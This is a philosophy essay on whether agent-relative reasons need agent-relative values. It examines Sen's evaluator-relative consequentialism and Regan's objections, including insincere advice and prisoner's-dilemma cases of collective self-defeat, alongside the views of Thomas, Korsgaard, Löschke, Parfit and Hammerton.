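In *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects* (2009), Caspar Hare defends a mild form of solipsism that he calls egocentric presentism. He proposes that the things I am aware of are simply present, and that other things are not. Most people would say instead that the things I am aware of are present *to me*, and that the things you are aware of are present to you. On Hare's view, other people are still conscious and feel pain, but their pains are not simply present.

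This would let people justify self-concern without relative value. Suppose either Jones or a stranger must suffer, and the pain would be equally severe for either. If Jones's pain would be present and the stranger's would not, Jones can say the outcome in which he suffers is simply worse. His preference for avoiding the pain would then follow from a single ranking of outcomes.

But Smith can say the same about his own experiences. If Smith is mistaken, Jones must believe that he happens to be the only person in the world with present experiences. If Smith is right from his own point of view, presence is relative to a point of view, and Jones has to explain why he should act on what is present from his. Even if Hare could answer this, his view would support concern for one's own experiences but not Jones's duties as a father, because Tommy's pain is no more present to Jones than John's is.

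Martin Lipman's *Standpoints* develops the view that reality contains many standpoints, each with its own facts, rather than a single privileged one. He defines a standpoint as anything relative to which some matter obtains, such as a time, a person or a physicist's frame of reference. He holds that what obtains relative to a standpoint is a genuine fact. If Lucy sits at one time and not at another, it is a fact that she sits and also a fact that she does not, although no coherent description can include both. Every true description therefore adopts some standpoint and leaves out some facts.

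Lipman illustrates his framework with time and leaves open what counts as a standpoint. Suppose that Jones and Smith are standpoints from which the boys' injuries differ in badness. Then it would be a fact that Tommy's injury is worse than John's, and also a fact that John's is worse than Tommy's. Jones could call Tommy's injury simply worse without implying that Smith is mistaken. This improves on the reading of Sen that lets each father call his own son's recovery simply better, because that reading requires Jones to regard Smith's evaluation as false. But Jones could not include both facts in one description. To explain why Smith acted rightly, he would have to adopt Smith's standpoint in place of his own, so he could not explain in a single account why each father should help his own son.

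For Lipman, one adopts a standpoint by immersing oneself in a representation of how things are from it. He stipulates that such thoughts do not feed into deliberation in the normal way, so someone immersed in the thought that Socrates is walking around Athens does not buy a ticket to go and see him. People can adopt standpoints other than their own, but they cannot choose their context, which depends on facts such as who and where they are. Jones can therefore adopt Smith's standpoint as well as his own, and adopting either one does not settle what he should do. His context includes the fact that he is Tommy's father, but Regan had already granted that Jones occupies his own standpoint in this empirical sense. Even if it were a fact that Tommy's injury is worse, Jones would still need a reason to deliberate from that fact rather than from the equally genuine fact that John's is worse.

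## Relative reasons without relative values

If Jones's evaluations are the same as everyone else's, they need not tie him to the position of Tommy's father. He and Smith could agree that their sons' injuries are equally bad and still have different reasons to act. Values would then be neutral, and only reasons would vary with a person's position. There would be only one ranking of outcomes, so Jones would not have to decide which to act on, and it would not matter that his being in the father's position is only an empirical fact.

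### What parents believe

Regan ends his paper with an observation he believes he owes to Parfit. Many people think that parents should promote their own children's interests, but few would say this is because a benefit to their own child is a greater good than the same benefit to another child, even from their own point of view. Most would admit that a benefit to the neighbour's child is just as good, but would still benefit their own and feel morally entitled to do so. Sen's theory may therefore be right about what parents should do but wrong about why.

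Regan cites no survey of parents, and a defender of Sen could reply that people who have never heard of the theory will not explain themselves in its terms. But the theory was meant to capture common-sense morality, so if parents explain themselves without mentioning relative goodness, the theory's defenders have to show that parents rely on it anyway.

Parents may instead rely on the idea, which Regan raised and set aside, that Jones *ought to care more* than Smith about Tommy's injury. This is a claim about Jones rather than the injury, so two broken legs can be equally bad even though Jones ought to care more about one of them. Philosophers who explain relative value in terms of fitting attitudes use this claim to define relative badness, but one can also accept the claim and hold that badness is neutral.

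Such a view has to give Jones a special reason to want *Tommy* to get help, not just a reason to perform his own parental duties. Suppose he can either drive Tommy to the clinic or lend Smith the car so that Smith can drive John. If all that matters is that parents help their own children, Jones should be indifferent between the two. Regan points out that ordinary people who favour their children are not indifferent in cases like this.

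Regan also notes that people who believe in constraints care about how someone produces an outcome. Suppose Jones rescues his own son from a burning building instead of Smith's. Now suppose that only the fire brigade can reach the boys, and Jones persuades them to save his son instead of Smith's. Many people see a difference between these cases. Sen could say that the outcomes differ, because he counts acts as part of outcomes. But it is simpler to say that Jones has different reasons for the two acts.

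### Captain Vere and Billy Budd

Alan Thomas develops a theory of relative reasons from a puzzle about Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. Budd, a sailor, strikes and kills a man. Captain Vere believes Budd is morally innocent but condemns him to death. The philosopher Peter Winch wrote in 1965 that he could not have acted as Vere did, but that in a sense Vere had acted rightly. He concluded that if one person says an act is right for him to do, and another says that he himself would be wrong to do it in a situation that is not relevantly different, they can both be correct. Winch did not mean that believing an act is right makes it right.

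Winch's conclusion conflicts with universalizability. According to *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006), which defends Winch, many moral realists would insist that he or Vere must have been mistaken. *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) rejects his use of the story, arguing that moral dilemmas arise only when moral theory gives no answer. On that view, the story shows a need for better theory and does not show that there can be two correct answers.

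Thomas finds Winch's description compelling, but it conflicts with his beliefs that people can know what is valuable, that moral reasons are impartial, and that the values in a situation determine what reasons there are. If Winch and Vere agree about all the values, it is hard to see how they could correctly reach different verdicts about what to do.

David Wiggins suggested that many values are at stake and that the two men may weigh them differently. Thomas replies that there could still be a single best verdict, even with many values. He also declines to explain the difference by Vere's character, because he thinks this confuses the reasons Vere has with his psychological ability to recognize them.

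### Transforming a judgement from one viewpoint to another

Thomas's own solution has these steps:

1. A moral judgement has two aspects. As an evaluation, such as the judgement that hanging Budd would be unjust, it is true or false. As a *maxim*, it describes the situation in the way an agent would use in finally deciding what he has most reason to do.
2. To find out how deeply a judgement depends on a viewpoint, we can ask whether it is possible to transform it systematically from one viewpoint to another.
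3. Evaluations pass this test, so the values in a situation are the same for everyone.
4. Maxims fail it, because they function as reasons only relative to an agent's location.
5. An agent's location consists in being the doer or a viewer of a possible act, not in being a particular person.
6. Two people can therefore agree about the values and correctly reach different verdicts about what to do.

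Thomas illustrates the test with colours and qualia. Our colour judgements depend on a human viewpoint, since creatures with other senses might not share our concepts of colour. But these judgements are stable across people who share that viewpoint, and we accept that physical things really are coloured. Qualia are what it is like for a person to have sensations. If they exist, we cannot easily separate them from that person's grasp of them, and judgements about them are not stable even from one individual to another. Thomas thinks this is why we doubt that such judgements are objective.

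On Thomas's view, values resemble colours in this respect. Beings without human concerns might have no concept of cruelty, but people who have the concept can recognize the same cruelty whether they are committing the act or watching it. A maxim is not shared between agent and observer in this way. Winch can sympathize with Vere and imagine having to decide whether to hang Budd, but this does not give him Vere's reason, because he is not the person who will do it.

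The test works less well as an argument against Sen. If we describe the father's judgement as "Tommy's injury is worse relative to his father", Smith can accept it too, and by that standard relative values also transform. So do relative reasons, since Winch can judge that Vere has a reason to act, even though he cannot take over Vere's decision. The third step therefore needs separate support, and Thomas acknowledges that he has assumed throughout that a situation's values are the same for all judges.

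Thomas has a better argument in the case of Othello. He shares Sen's intuition that Othello's relation to Desdemona's death is special, but finds it equally intuitive that the evil Othello brings about is equally evil from every point of view, including Othello's. Sen has to reject this second intuition, whereas Thomas can accept both by explaining that Othello had a reason not to kill her that applied to him as the potential agent.

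Thomas also accuses Sen of counting the death's badness twice, once as an ordinary fact and again as a special fact about how bad it is for the person who caused it. This charge seems mistaken, because Sen thinks that goodness always depends on a position, so he has no position-free badness to count. On Sen's view, Othello has only one ranking, which gives extra weight to his having killed Desdemona.

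### Doers, viewers and fathers

To avoid what he calls moral narcissism, Thomas insists that the special reason belongs to the location and not to the individual. If Vere refused to hang Budd simply because he was Vere, he would seem to care more about himself than about Budd. But if he refused because *he* would be doing the killing, anyone in his place would have the same reason.

Thomas's theory therefore supports Winch less than it first appears to. Winch said that he could not have condemned Budd even in Vere's situation. But if Winch were the captain, he would be the one who has to act, and Thomas's theory would give him the same reason as Vere. Thomas explains how a person who has to act can differ from an onlooker, but not how two people could differ when each has to act. He says that he is adapting the example for his own purposes, so the omission is not an oversight, but it leaves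 Winch's most surprising claim unsupported.

Jones and Smith should also do different things when each is the one acting. A person's location would cover this case only if it included being a particular child's father, and Thomas does not extend location that far. He sets aside arguments based on an agent's personal point of view because he thinks they implicitly draw on certain values, and he wants a case in which the values are shared.

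One could still adopt his structure and add fatherhood to it. With illustrative numbers, the result would look like this:

| Outcome | Value, for everyone | Strength of Jones's reason to bring it about | Strength of Smith's reason to bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy gets the help | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| John gets the help | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The theory now has a separate column for value, in which the boys count equally. This is more than a change of label, though a defender of Sen may suspect otherwise, because the figures for the fathers' reasons are the same ones that earlier represented goodness relative to each father. Jones can now say, as Parfit expects parents to say, that helping John would be just as good, without having to add that it would be less good relative to himself.

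### Reasons as claims between people

Thomas treats the special status of maxims as needing no further explanation. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, looks for an explanation in relations between people. She thinks morality is concerned with how we should relate to one another, but that utilitarianism has left even its critics assuming that the business of morality is to bring something about.

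Korsgaard's first example is an ambition to write a book on Kant's ethics so good that all ethics classes will require it. She thinks that *someone* should write such a book, and she wants to be that someone. The book would be a neutral good, but her wish to be the one who writes it is about her. If that wish were a reason in its own right, she would have a reason to stop a rival from writing the book, and she denies that she has one. Love has a similar structure. A person in love thinks that someone should make the loved one happy and wants very much to be that someone, but trying to prevent anyone else from doing it would be a perversion of love.

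This fits what parents say about the value of helping their children. Jones can think that Tommy's recovery is good, whoever brings it about, and still want to be the one who helps him. But someone should help John too. If Jones's wish to be the one who helps Tommy is not a reason, he still needs a reason to choose Tommy when he can help only one boy. Korsgaard says that friendships, marriages and local communities may be sources of claims, as our common humanity is. Jones could then have a special reason to help Tommy because Tommy has a special claim on his father.

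In discussing constraints, Korsgaard explains why a claim is more than a private reason. In an example from Nagel, you can save someone's life only if an old woman helps you, and she will help only if you twist her grandchild's arm until he screams. Nagel holds that your reason not to do this is relative to you. Korsgaard compares it with a relative reason to climb Kilimanjaro. If you have such a reason and stay at home, I may think you irrational, but it is none of my business. If your reason not to twist the child's arm were yours in the same way, whether you acted on it would be none of the child's business, but the child plainly has grounds for complaint.

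Korsgaard concludes that agent and victim share the reason. The victim can ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", and the agent has to recognize that he would resent it. Following Kant, she holds that we treat people as mere means when we treat them in ways they could not possibly consent to.

She applies this to an example from Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to release nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. Korsgaard thinks that Jim should find out what the captives want. If one of them steps forward, asks Jim to shoot him and forgives him in advance, that helps, though it does not make the killing harmless. If the captives are pacifists who would rather die than have an innocent man kill for them, refusing becomes much more attractive. The numbers of deaths are the same in both versions, so a theory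 based only on those numbers could not explain the difference.

Korsgaard presents her argument as an attack on the distinction between relative and neutral values, but it does not show that reasons can't be relative. My promise to meet you is a standard example of a relative reason, yet you can complain if I don't come, so a reason can be relative in form without being private. Korsgaard grants in a note that the logical distinction covers every case, and says she disagrees with Nagel's account of where reasons come from.

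The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that she sometimes confuses neutral reasons with "essentially shared" ones. A reason for someone to act is essentially shared if everyone else has equal reason to promote that person's acting that way. The entry's example is the principle that an act's being a violent assault is a reason not to do it. This reason is neutral because it can be stated without special reference to the agent, but it does not follow that anyone has a reason to reduce the total number of assaults. A child whose arm you are twisting can complain whether or not the principle implies this.

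Korsgaard also disagrees with Thomas about value. She assumes that values and reasons correspond directly, and holds that both arise from relations between people. Thomas objects that we can know that an act is cruel, and that we do not give it this status. He still thinks her account of constraints is compatible with his, so one can keep his neutral values and use her account to explain why an agent's relation to a victim gives the agent a special reason.

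### Valuing one's own concern

In *Agent-Relative Reasons as Second-Order Value Responses*, Löschke (2020) tries to derive relative reasons from neutral values. On this proposal, a person who acts on a relative reason is responding to the neutral value of their own appropriate response to something valuable.

For example, the recovery of Jones's son Tommy has neutral value, and Jones responds appropriately by caring about it. Jones's concern is also valuable, and Smith can recognize this as well as Jones can. When Jones takes Tommy to hospital, he responds both to the value of Tommy's recovery and to the value of his own concern. Smith could respond to the value of Tommy's recovery, but Jones's concern is not his own. Jones therefore has an additional reason, although every value involved is neutral.

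The difficulty is that Smith's concern for John has neutral value too. If Jones should simply promote valuable concern, it should not matter whose concern it is. Kimbo has enough antivenom for either his own daughter or two other children. On this view, he would have to give it to the other children's parents, because then two parents could act on their concern and only one could not.

Löschke's proposal avoids this result only if promoting something is not always the right way to respond to its value. This is plausible for friendship. People value their friendships mainly by being good friends, and it would be strange to neglect a friend in order to arrange two friendships between strangers. Similarly, Jones can respond to the value of his concern by acting out of it. He can help Smith act on Smith's concern, but he cannot act out of that concern himself. This gives Jones's own position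 a role it lacked in Sen's theory. But the role comes from a principle about how to respond to value, since the value of a father's concern is the same whoever the father is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another of Löschke's ideas, which it calls a perspective-based account of relative reasons. On this account, a consideration can be a reason for everyone while its strength depends on the agent's perspective. Jones and Smith would both have a reason to help Tommy, but Jones's would be stronger. This matches the table above, where each man has some reason to help the other's son.

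### Why one's own reasons bind

Regan could now ask Jones why he acts on the reasons of Tommy's father instead of those of John's father. This question is easier to answer than the one about rankings. If fatherhood gives Smith a reason to favour John, it is a reason *for Smith*, and Jones can acknowledge it without having it himself. Similarly, Jones can know that Smith owes the bank money without wondering why he should pay his own debts and not Smith's, because a debt always belongs to a particular person.

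Schroeder (2007), in *Reasons and agent-neutrality*, supports this way of thinking about reasons. Some philosophers analyse "a reason for Jones to help" in terms of a more basic notion, "a reason to help", which mentions nobody. Schroeder argues that a reason for someone is the more basic notion. If he is right, we do not have to find a reason first and then show that it applies to Jones.

A defender of relative value might say that goodness relative to Jones is likewise already Jones's. But Regan could grant that an outcome was good relative to Jones and still ask why Jones should pursue it. This question is easier to answer in terms of reasons, because saying that Jones has a reason to pursue the outcome already means that something counts in favour of his doing so, which is closer to the conclusion that he should.

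We still need to explain why being Tommy's father should give Jones a stronger reason. Thomas requires maxims to be impartially acceptable, which he takes to mean roughly that others could not reasonably reject them. "Every parent may put his own child first" might pass this test, since Smith can use the same principle, but "Everyone should put Tommy first" would not. However, this condition shows only that Smith has no complaint if Jones favours Tommy, and Jones might still be free not to. Korsgaard's idea of a claim gives a more direct answer, because Tommy could complain if his father left him in pain to help a boy whose own father was standing by. This raises the question of why children have such claims on their parents, but the answer does not depend on how many rankings of outcomes there are.

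In one respect, neutral values make Jones's position harder to defend. Kimbo has to admit that saving two children would be better than saving his daughter, and still say that he should save her. On Sen's theory, he could call her survival better relative to him, and so at least be pursuing what was best by his own ranking. Anyone who believes in relative reasons but only neutral values has to accept that people sometimes ought to bring about an outcome that they correctly judge to be worse.

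### What a consequentialist would give up

Consequentialists cannot easily accept agent-relative reasons without agent-relative values. In *The Value of Caring*, Löschke (2017) describes the classical view as one on which the strength of a reason for an act depends on how much value the act would bring about. On this view, the strongest reasons always favour the act that would produce the most value. But if Jones has a stronger reason to help Tommy although helping John would be just as good, or even slightly better, the strength of his reasons does not match the value of his acts. Consequentialists could not solve this by assigning more neutral value to helping Tommy, because that would give Smith a stronger reason to help Tommy too.

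They would also lose their explanation of why Franz must not murder one person to prevent two murders. On a theory of relative reasons, he can agree that two murders are worse than one and still have a decisive reason to refrain. Samuel Scheffler, whom Korsgaard quotes, found "an apparent air of irrationality" in the idea that someone could have a reason not to do a certain kind of act without having an equal reason to prevent such acts. Relative rankings were meant to remove this puzzle. Korsgaard replies that the idea is puzzling only if morality is about what we bring about, but consequentialists can't accept that reply without giving up consequentialism.

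Löschke's second-order proposal is less drastic because it keeps value as the source of all reasons. But a consequentialist who adopted it would still have to give up the principle that we should always respond to value by producing as much of it as possible. The best outcome would then not necessarily be the one an agent ought to choose.

The size of this loss depends partly on whether Regan is right about relative value. If he is, Sen's version of consequentialism also needs a principle that goodness does not explain. A theory of relative reasons needs its own principles about parents, promises and victims, but these are not supposed to follow from what is good. Under such a theory, Franz, Hans and Jens can also judge outcomes by a common standard. If Franz refrains and the other two commit their murders, all three can agree that this was the worse outcome and that Franz was right not to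 prevent it by killing.

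## Conflicting aims, insincere advice and mutual loss

Consequentialists who accept relative value must accept that morality can give people conflicting aims. Besides arguing that relative goodness fails to explain why acts are right, Regan thinks these conflicts have bad results in practice. If each father must make the outcome as good as possible relative to himself, Smith will sometimes have to mislead Jones. The two fathers can also end up with an outcome that is worse relative to each of them than another they could have had.

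### Why harmony cannot be an ideal

Regan contrasts moral theories based on rights and duties with those based on the good, and admits that he is oversimplifying. The first kind gives each person a private space to act as he likes, so long as he does not invade anyone else's. The second kind is more "compulsory", because it specifies what all of a person's actions should aim at.

In a theory based on rights, people's projects may conflict, but they don't have to. If Jones and Smith came to share all their projects, neither would wrong anyone, so a believer in rights can regard such harmony as ideal. Neutral consequentialism goes further and requires everyone to have the same ultimate aims. An evaluator-relative theory also dictates people's aims, but it requires Jones to give extra weight to his son Tommy and Smith to give extra weight to his son John. If Jones came to care about the boys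 equally, the fathers would agree more, but Jones would no longer be valuing outcomes as the theory requires. So someone who accepts the theory cannot regard such harmony as ideal.

The one exception Regan allows is a theory that gives each person only the task of satisfying his own desires, since those desires might happen to agree. But he thinks a point of view on the good should have more substance than that, and then different points of view will conflict.

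Jones and Smith both think it best that both boys get help, however, so they would have nothing to compete for if there were enough for everyone. A believer in relative value can hope for a world like that, but he cannot hope that the fathers would agree on whom to help if there were enough for only one. Such agreement might not be ideal either, since many people would think that a father who no longer minded which boy got the help had lost something.

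### Smith's advice to Jones

Suppose Jones can help only one boy and asks Smith which one he should help. According to the theory, Jones ought to help Tommy. But giving advice is itself an act, so Smith must give the advice that has the best outcome relative to Smith. On the scores used earlier, helping John has an outcome worth 3 relative to Smith, and helping Tommy has one worth 1. If Jones will follow the advice, Smith ought to say "Help John", although Smith knows that helping John would be wrong for Jones. Philosophers had often objected to egoism because it too can require insincere advice.

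If Jones accepts the theory too, he can predict this and has no reason to listen. Chess players don't ask their opponents which move to make, but people expect to be able to ask one another what is right.

A defender of relative value might reply that neutral theories sometimes require insincere advice too. Suppose all value is neutral, John needs the help more, and Jones is so contrary that he always does the opposite of what Smith advises. Smith should then say "Help Tommy". Regan doesn't consider how bad this is, because he sees an enormous difference between the two cases. On the neutral theory, adviser and advisee share one ranking, so even when Smith advises insincerely, he is trying to get Jones to do what Jones ought to do, whereas on the relative theory he is trying to get Jones to do what Jones ought not to do.

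Another defence is to add a constraint that requires sincere advice. Regan replies that this concedes a disadvantage of relative value for anyone who wants a theory based entirely on consequences. That reply seems too quick, because Sen counts acts as part of outcomes. If Smith deceives Jones, the deception itself could make the outcome worse relative to Smith. If it made the outcome worse by more than 2, it would outweigh what Smith gains by getting the help for John.

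Hammerton defends relative value in this way against Philip Pettit, who warned that agent-relative theories lead to a "moral civil war". Hammerton points out that common-sense morality forbids people to force, manipulate or otherwise influence others to act wrongly, even when this would serve their own relative good. A relative ranking can therefore place Jones helping Tommy above Smith using such means to get Jones to help John. Hammerton thinks Sen gave a similar answer to Regan in 1983.

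Regan also points out that the problem extends well beyond advice. Smith might keep quiet about how ill Tommy is, or arrange for Jones to come across John first. Whenever Smith's act will affect what Jones does, Smith has an incentive to steer Jones towards the wrong choice. Regan wonders how much evaluation by consequences would remain in a theory with enough constraints to prevent all this. A general penalty for leading others to act wrongly would cover every case, but someone would have to decide its size. A small penalty would still permit Smith to deceive Jones when John's life is at stake, while a penalty that nothing could outweigh would be an absolute constraint. This difficulty is not new, since defenders of relative value already face the same choice with murder.

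In a note, Regan considers making Smith value Jones's acting rightly for its own sake, but dismisses this as too gimmicky and too complicated.

Even if a constraint keeps Smith honest, his aims still conflict with Jones's. He will say "You ought to help Tommy" and hope that Jones ignores him. He might beg Jones to help John without pretending that Jones ought to, though on a strict view he would still be influencing Jones to act wrongly. A decent but desperate father might well behave like this, so for a theory meant to capture common-sense morality, the conflict is a weaker objection than a duty to deceive would be.

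### How both fathers can lose

In Regan's next case, each father can benefit his own child or give a greater benefit to the other father's child. They cannot make an effective agreement, and neither can affect what the other does. Regan gives no figures, so suppose that each father can give his own child 2 units of benefit or the other's child 3, and that he counts benefits to his own child double.

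| | Smith helps John | Smith helps Tommy |
|---|---|---|
| **Jones helps Tommy** | Tommy gets 2, John gets 2. Score: 6 for Jones, 6 for Smith | Tommy gets 5, John gets 0. Score: 10 for Jones, 5 for Smith |
| **Jones helps John** | Tommy gets 0, John gets 5. Score: 5 for Jones, 10 for Smith | Tommy gets 3, John gets 3. Score: 9 for Jones, 9 for Smith |

Whatever Smith does, Jones adds 4 to the score relative to himself by helping Tommy and only 3 by helping John, so he ought to help Tommy. By the same reasoning, Smith ought to help John. Each boy then gets 2, and the outcome scores 6 relative to each father. If each man had helped the other's child instead, each boy would have got 3 and the outcome would have scored 9 relative to each father. By doing what the theory requires, the two men bring about the outcome that both rank lower.

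The case has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both inform than if both stay silent.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *a* be what a father can give his own child, *b* what he can give the other's, and *w* the weight he puts on benefits to his own child. He ought to help his own child if *wa* is greater than *b*. The swap is better on both rankings if *b* is greater than *a*. So both fathers do worse by their own rankings whenever *b* lies between *a* and *wa*, here between 2 and 4. If Jones could give John 5, he ought to do so even on the relative theory. For a neutral theory *w* is 1, so there is no such range, and both fathers would give 3.

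Neutral theories can still have bad results when people fail to coordinate. In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart (2023) discusses two doctors, Slice and Patch, who can save a patient only by operating together. Each knows that the other will stay at home with a child who has flu, and it would be cruel to the patient if only one turned up. So each does best to stay at home, and the patient dies. But if Patch were going to the hospital, Slice ought to go too, whereas Jones ought to help Tommy whatever Smith does. Regan argued in a 1980 book that when a group's pattern of behaviour has the best consequences, every member satisfies act-utilitarianism, given how the others behave. On the relative theory, the fathers can reach the outcome that scores 9 only if both act wrongly.

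### Collective self-defeat

Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, had already asked whether following a moral theory could frustrate the aims the theory gives people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, in some cases, each person's theory-given aims are certain to be worse achieved if everyone successfully follows the theory than if nobody does. The word "successfully" rules out cases where things go badly because of mistakes or bad luck.

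This problem also arises without relative value. Parfit's target is common-sense morality in general, on which people have special obligations to their children, patients, clients and others. If all value is neutral but Jones has a stronger reason to help Tommy, the fathers can still end up with the outcome in which each boy gets 2. Both would judge that outcome worse, so replacing relative values with relative reasons does not avoid the loss.

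It also makes no difference if a father's aim is to help his child *himself*. In one of Parfit's cases, each of two parents can either enable himself to give his own child some benefit or enable the other parent to give that parent's child a greater one. If both enable themselves, each can do less for his own child than if both had enabled the other.

The problem affects constraints as well. Semrau and Forcehimes, in *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better*, hold that a moral theory must never imply that everyone has more reason to prefer the world where everyone acts impermissibly to the world where everyone acts permissibly. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-relative consequentialism and collective self-defeat*, describes the example they use against agent-relative consequentialism. Debbie and Charlie will each kill three children unless treated. Each has a drug that can prevent either one of their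 own killings or two of the other's. If, as before, a killing scores −3 relative to the killer and −1 relative to anyone else, Debbie gains 3 by treating herself and only 2 by treating Charlie. She therefore ought to treat herself, and Charlie ought to do the same. Each then kills two children, which scores −8 relative to each of them. If they had treated each other, each would have killed one, for a score of −4.

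A theory that makes value relative to times might avoid the problem in this example. If a killing has extra weight for Debbie only while she is committing it, then when she decides how to use the drug, her later killings count the same as Charlie's, and she should give it to him. This would not resolve the case of the two fathers, because their relation to their sons lasts.

Parfit thinks dilemmas between two parents are unlikely, but versions with many people are common. Each of a group of poor fishermen can feed his own children slightly better by not limiting his catch, but if none of them limits his catch, all the children will be much hungrier. How often such dilemmas arise depends on how partial the parents are. A fisherman who counts his own children double should limit his catch if this benefits other children, in total, more than twice as much as it harms his own.

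Stronger partiality can have terrible results. In Parfit's extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of his own or three of the other's. If both save one of their own, two children survive instead of six. Parfit thinks parents who love their children may find it impossible to save the other's children instead. He also thinks it is better on the whole that parents have such love.

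### Agreements and revisions

If the fathers could communicate, each could promise to help the other's child if the other promised the same. Parfit points out that common-sense morality would itself require this, because making the promise is the best thing Jones can do for Tommy. But the promise must have some moral weight of its own. Once Smith has helped Tommy, the outcome relative to Jones scores 10 if Jones breaks his promise and 9 if he keeps it, so breaking the promise must itself lower that score by more than 1. A defender of relative value can easily accept that. The remaining problem is that people often cannot make agreements, especially in large groups.

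Parfit proposes revising common-sense morality for such cases, where it is self-defeating. Ideally, everyone should do whatever would better achieve each person's aims. Since some people will not do this, each person ought to do it if he believes that enough others will. "Enough" means the smallest number at which those who cooperate achieve their aims better than if nobody had cooperated. With only two fathers, both must cooperate, so Jones ought to help John if he believes that Smith will help Tommy.

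A relative consequentialist cannot add these rules, because consequentialism has only one rule, to bring about the best outcome. Hammerton therefore changes the rankings. In cases like this one, each person's ranking puts the outcome in which everyone cooperates above every other outcome. The swap would then have to score more than 10 relative to each father.

Suppose it scores 11. If Jones expects Smith to help Tommy, Jones ought to help John, since 11 is more than 10. If he expects Smith to help John, Jones ought to help Tommy, since 6 is more than 5. Both fathers may still help their own children if each expects the other to. But this outcome is no longer certain when both follow the theory, and they can reach the better one without acting wrongly. They are in much the same position as Slice and Patch.

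The extra 2 points may seem *ad hoc*, since the boys still get only 3 each. Hammerton replies that relative theories already contain many different principles, and that a small revision to answer a serious objection is legitimate. Elsewhere, he concedes that the revision does feel a little *ad hoc* and that a completely neutral theory would be simpler. He also cites Parfit's view that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts and ignore what people do together, although Frank Jackson has disputed this. Several critics of Parfit argue that common-sense morality already has rules that prevent self-defeat, in which case relative rankings based on it need no revision.

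Hammerton describes a standard move, which is to adjust the rankings until they give the right verdict. Regan objects to this. If the swap ranks higher only because Jones ought to take part in it, its ranking cannot explain why he ought to. I think Parfit's remarks about free-riders suggest a better defence. When a parent does not contribute and other parents do, his children benefit at the expense of theirs. Jones might well be uneasy afterwards if Tommy got 5 and John got nothing because Smith was generous and Jones was not. That would be a reason for Jones to rank this outcome lower, even when he has nothing left to decide.

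Parfit also considers a wholly neutral version of common-sense morality, on which each of us should promote everyone's moral aims. He does not think self-defeat is enough to support it. The swap is better by both fathers' rankings, but if everyone always followed the neutral version, some people's aims would be worse achieved than before. Anyone who says this doesn't matter because most people's aims would be better achieved is assuming that value is neutral.

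### Whether self-defeat is an objection

Fullhart denies that self-defeat is by itself a reason to reject a theory of what people ought to do. When Jones asks what *he* should do, his options are to help Tommy or to help John, and Smith's choice is part of his circumstances. When the fathers ask what *they* should do, their options include the swap. Because the options differ, the theory can give the two questions different answers without contradiction. Fullhart thinks Jones should act on the answer to his own question, since he cannot choose for Smith. If the situation will recur indefinitely, Jones may have reason to cooperate anyway, because Smith can respond to what Jones does.

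Parfit would accept a defence like this for the Self-interest Theory, which is about what it is rational for each individual to do. But he argues that on most views morality is "essentially a collective code", an answer to how we should all act, so it has to succeed when we all follow it. On a Kantian view, for example, Jones could not rationally will that every father favour his own child when this would be worse for every child, including Tommy. This argument does not assume neutral value, because the outcome is worse by each father's own ranking.

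Fullhart accepts that morality may have to meet special standards of this kind, but replies that this would not settle what Jones ought to do all things considered. He also suggests that partiality towards one's own children might not be a moral matter. That would do little to help Sen's theory, which is about moral goodness.

### From conflicting requirements to conflicting goods

If believing in relative value had bad results, this would not show that the belief was false. Parfit makes a similar point about neutral consequentialism. If everyone always tried directly to bring about the best outcome, he thinks, the outcome would be worse than if they had certain other desires and dispositions, but this does not refute the theory. Regan's argument against conflicting goods does not rely on the effects of believing in them:

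1. What is good, or good from a person's point of view, is something that person is morally required to promote.
2. So if there were conflicting goods of the kind Sen describes, different people would be morally required to promote conflicting goods.
3. It is implausible that different people are morally required to promote conflicting goods.
4. So it is implausible that there are conflicting goods of this kind.

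A consequentialist can hardly reject the first premise, but others who believe in relative value can. They could say that Tommy's recovery merits more gladness from Jones than from Smith, without saying what either of them must do about it.

Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise. Regan allows that it may be right for different agents to devote their attention and energy to different people and projects. A neutral theory can explain this as a sensible division of labour. But common-sense morality goes further, since most people think that when only one boy can be helped, Jones ought to help Tommy and Smith, in his place, ought to help John.

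The bad results give the third premise only limited support. The mutual loss is a reason to revise the theory in cases where everyone would do better by cooperating, but when only one boy can be helped, no swap exists that both fathers would prefer. The advice problem is a reason to forbid Smith to mislead Jones, but not to deny that their aims conflict. The remaining support for the premise is the thought that morality should not set people against each other.

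In *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, Hammerton (2017) argues, against Regan, that common-sense morality commits us to agent-relative values. He reasons that common-sense morality and moral theory both link moral value to rules that require people to maximize some state of affairs, and that common-sense morality contains agent-relative rules of this kind. Like Regan, he links goods to requirements to promote them, but he accepts the conflicting goods, while Regan gives up the conflicting requirements.

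Someone who accepts relative reasons but not relative values cannot easily use Regan's argument against Sen. If morality cannot require the fathers to pursue conflicting aims, then Jones's stronger reason to help Tommy is also in doubt, whether or not we call Tommy's recovery better relative to Jones.
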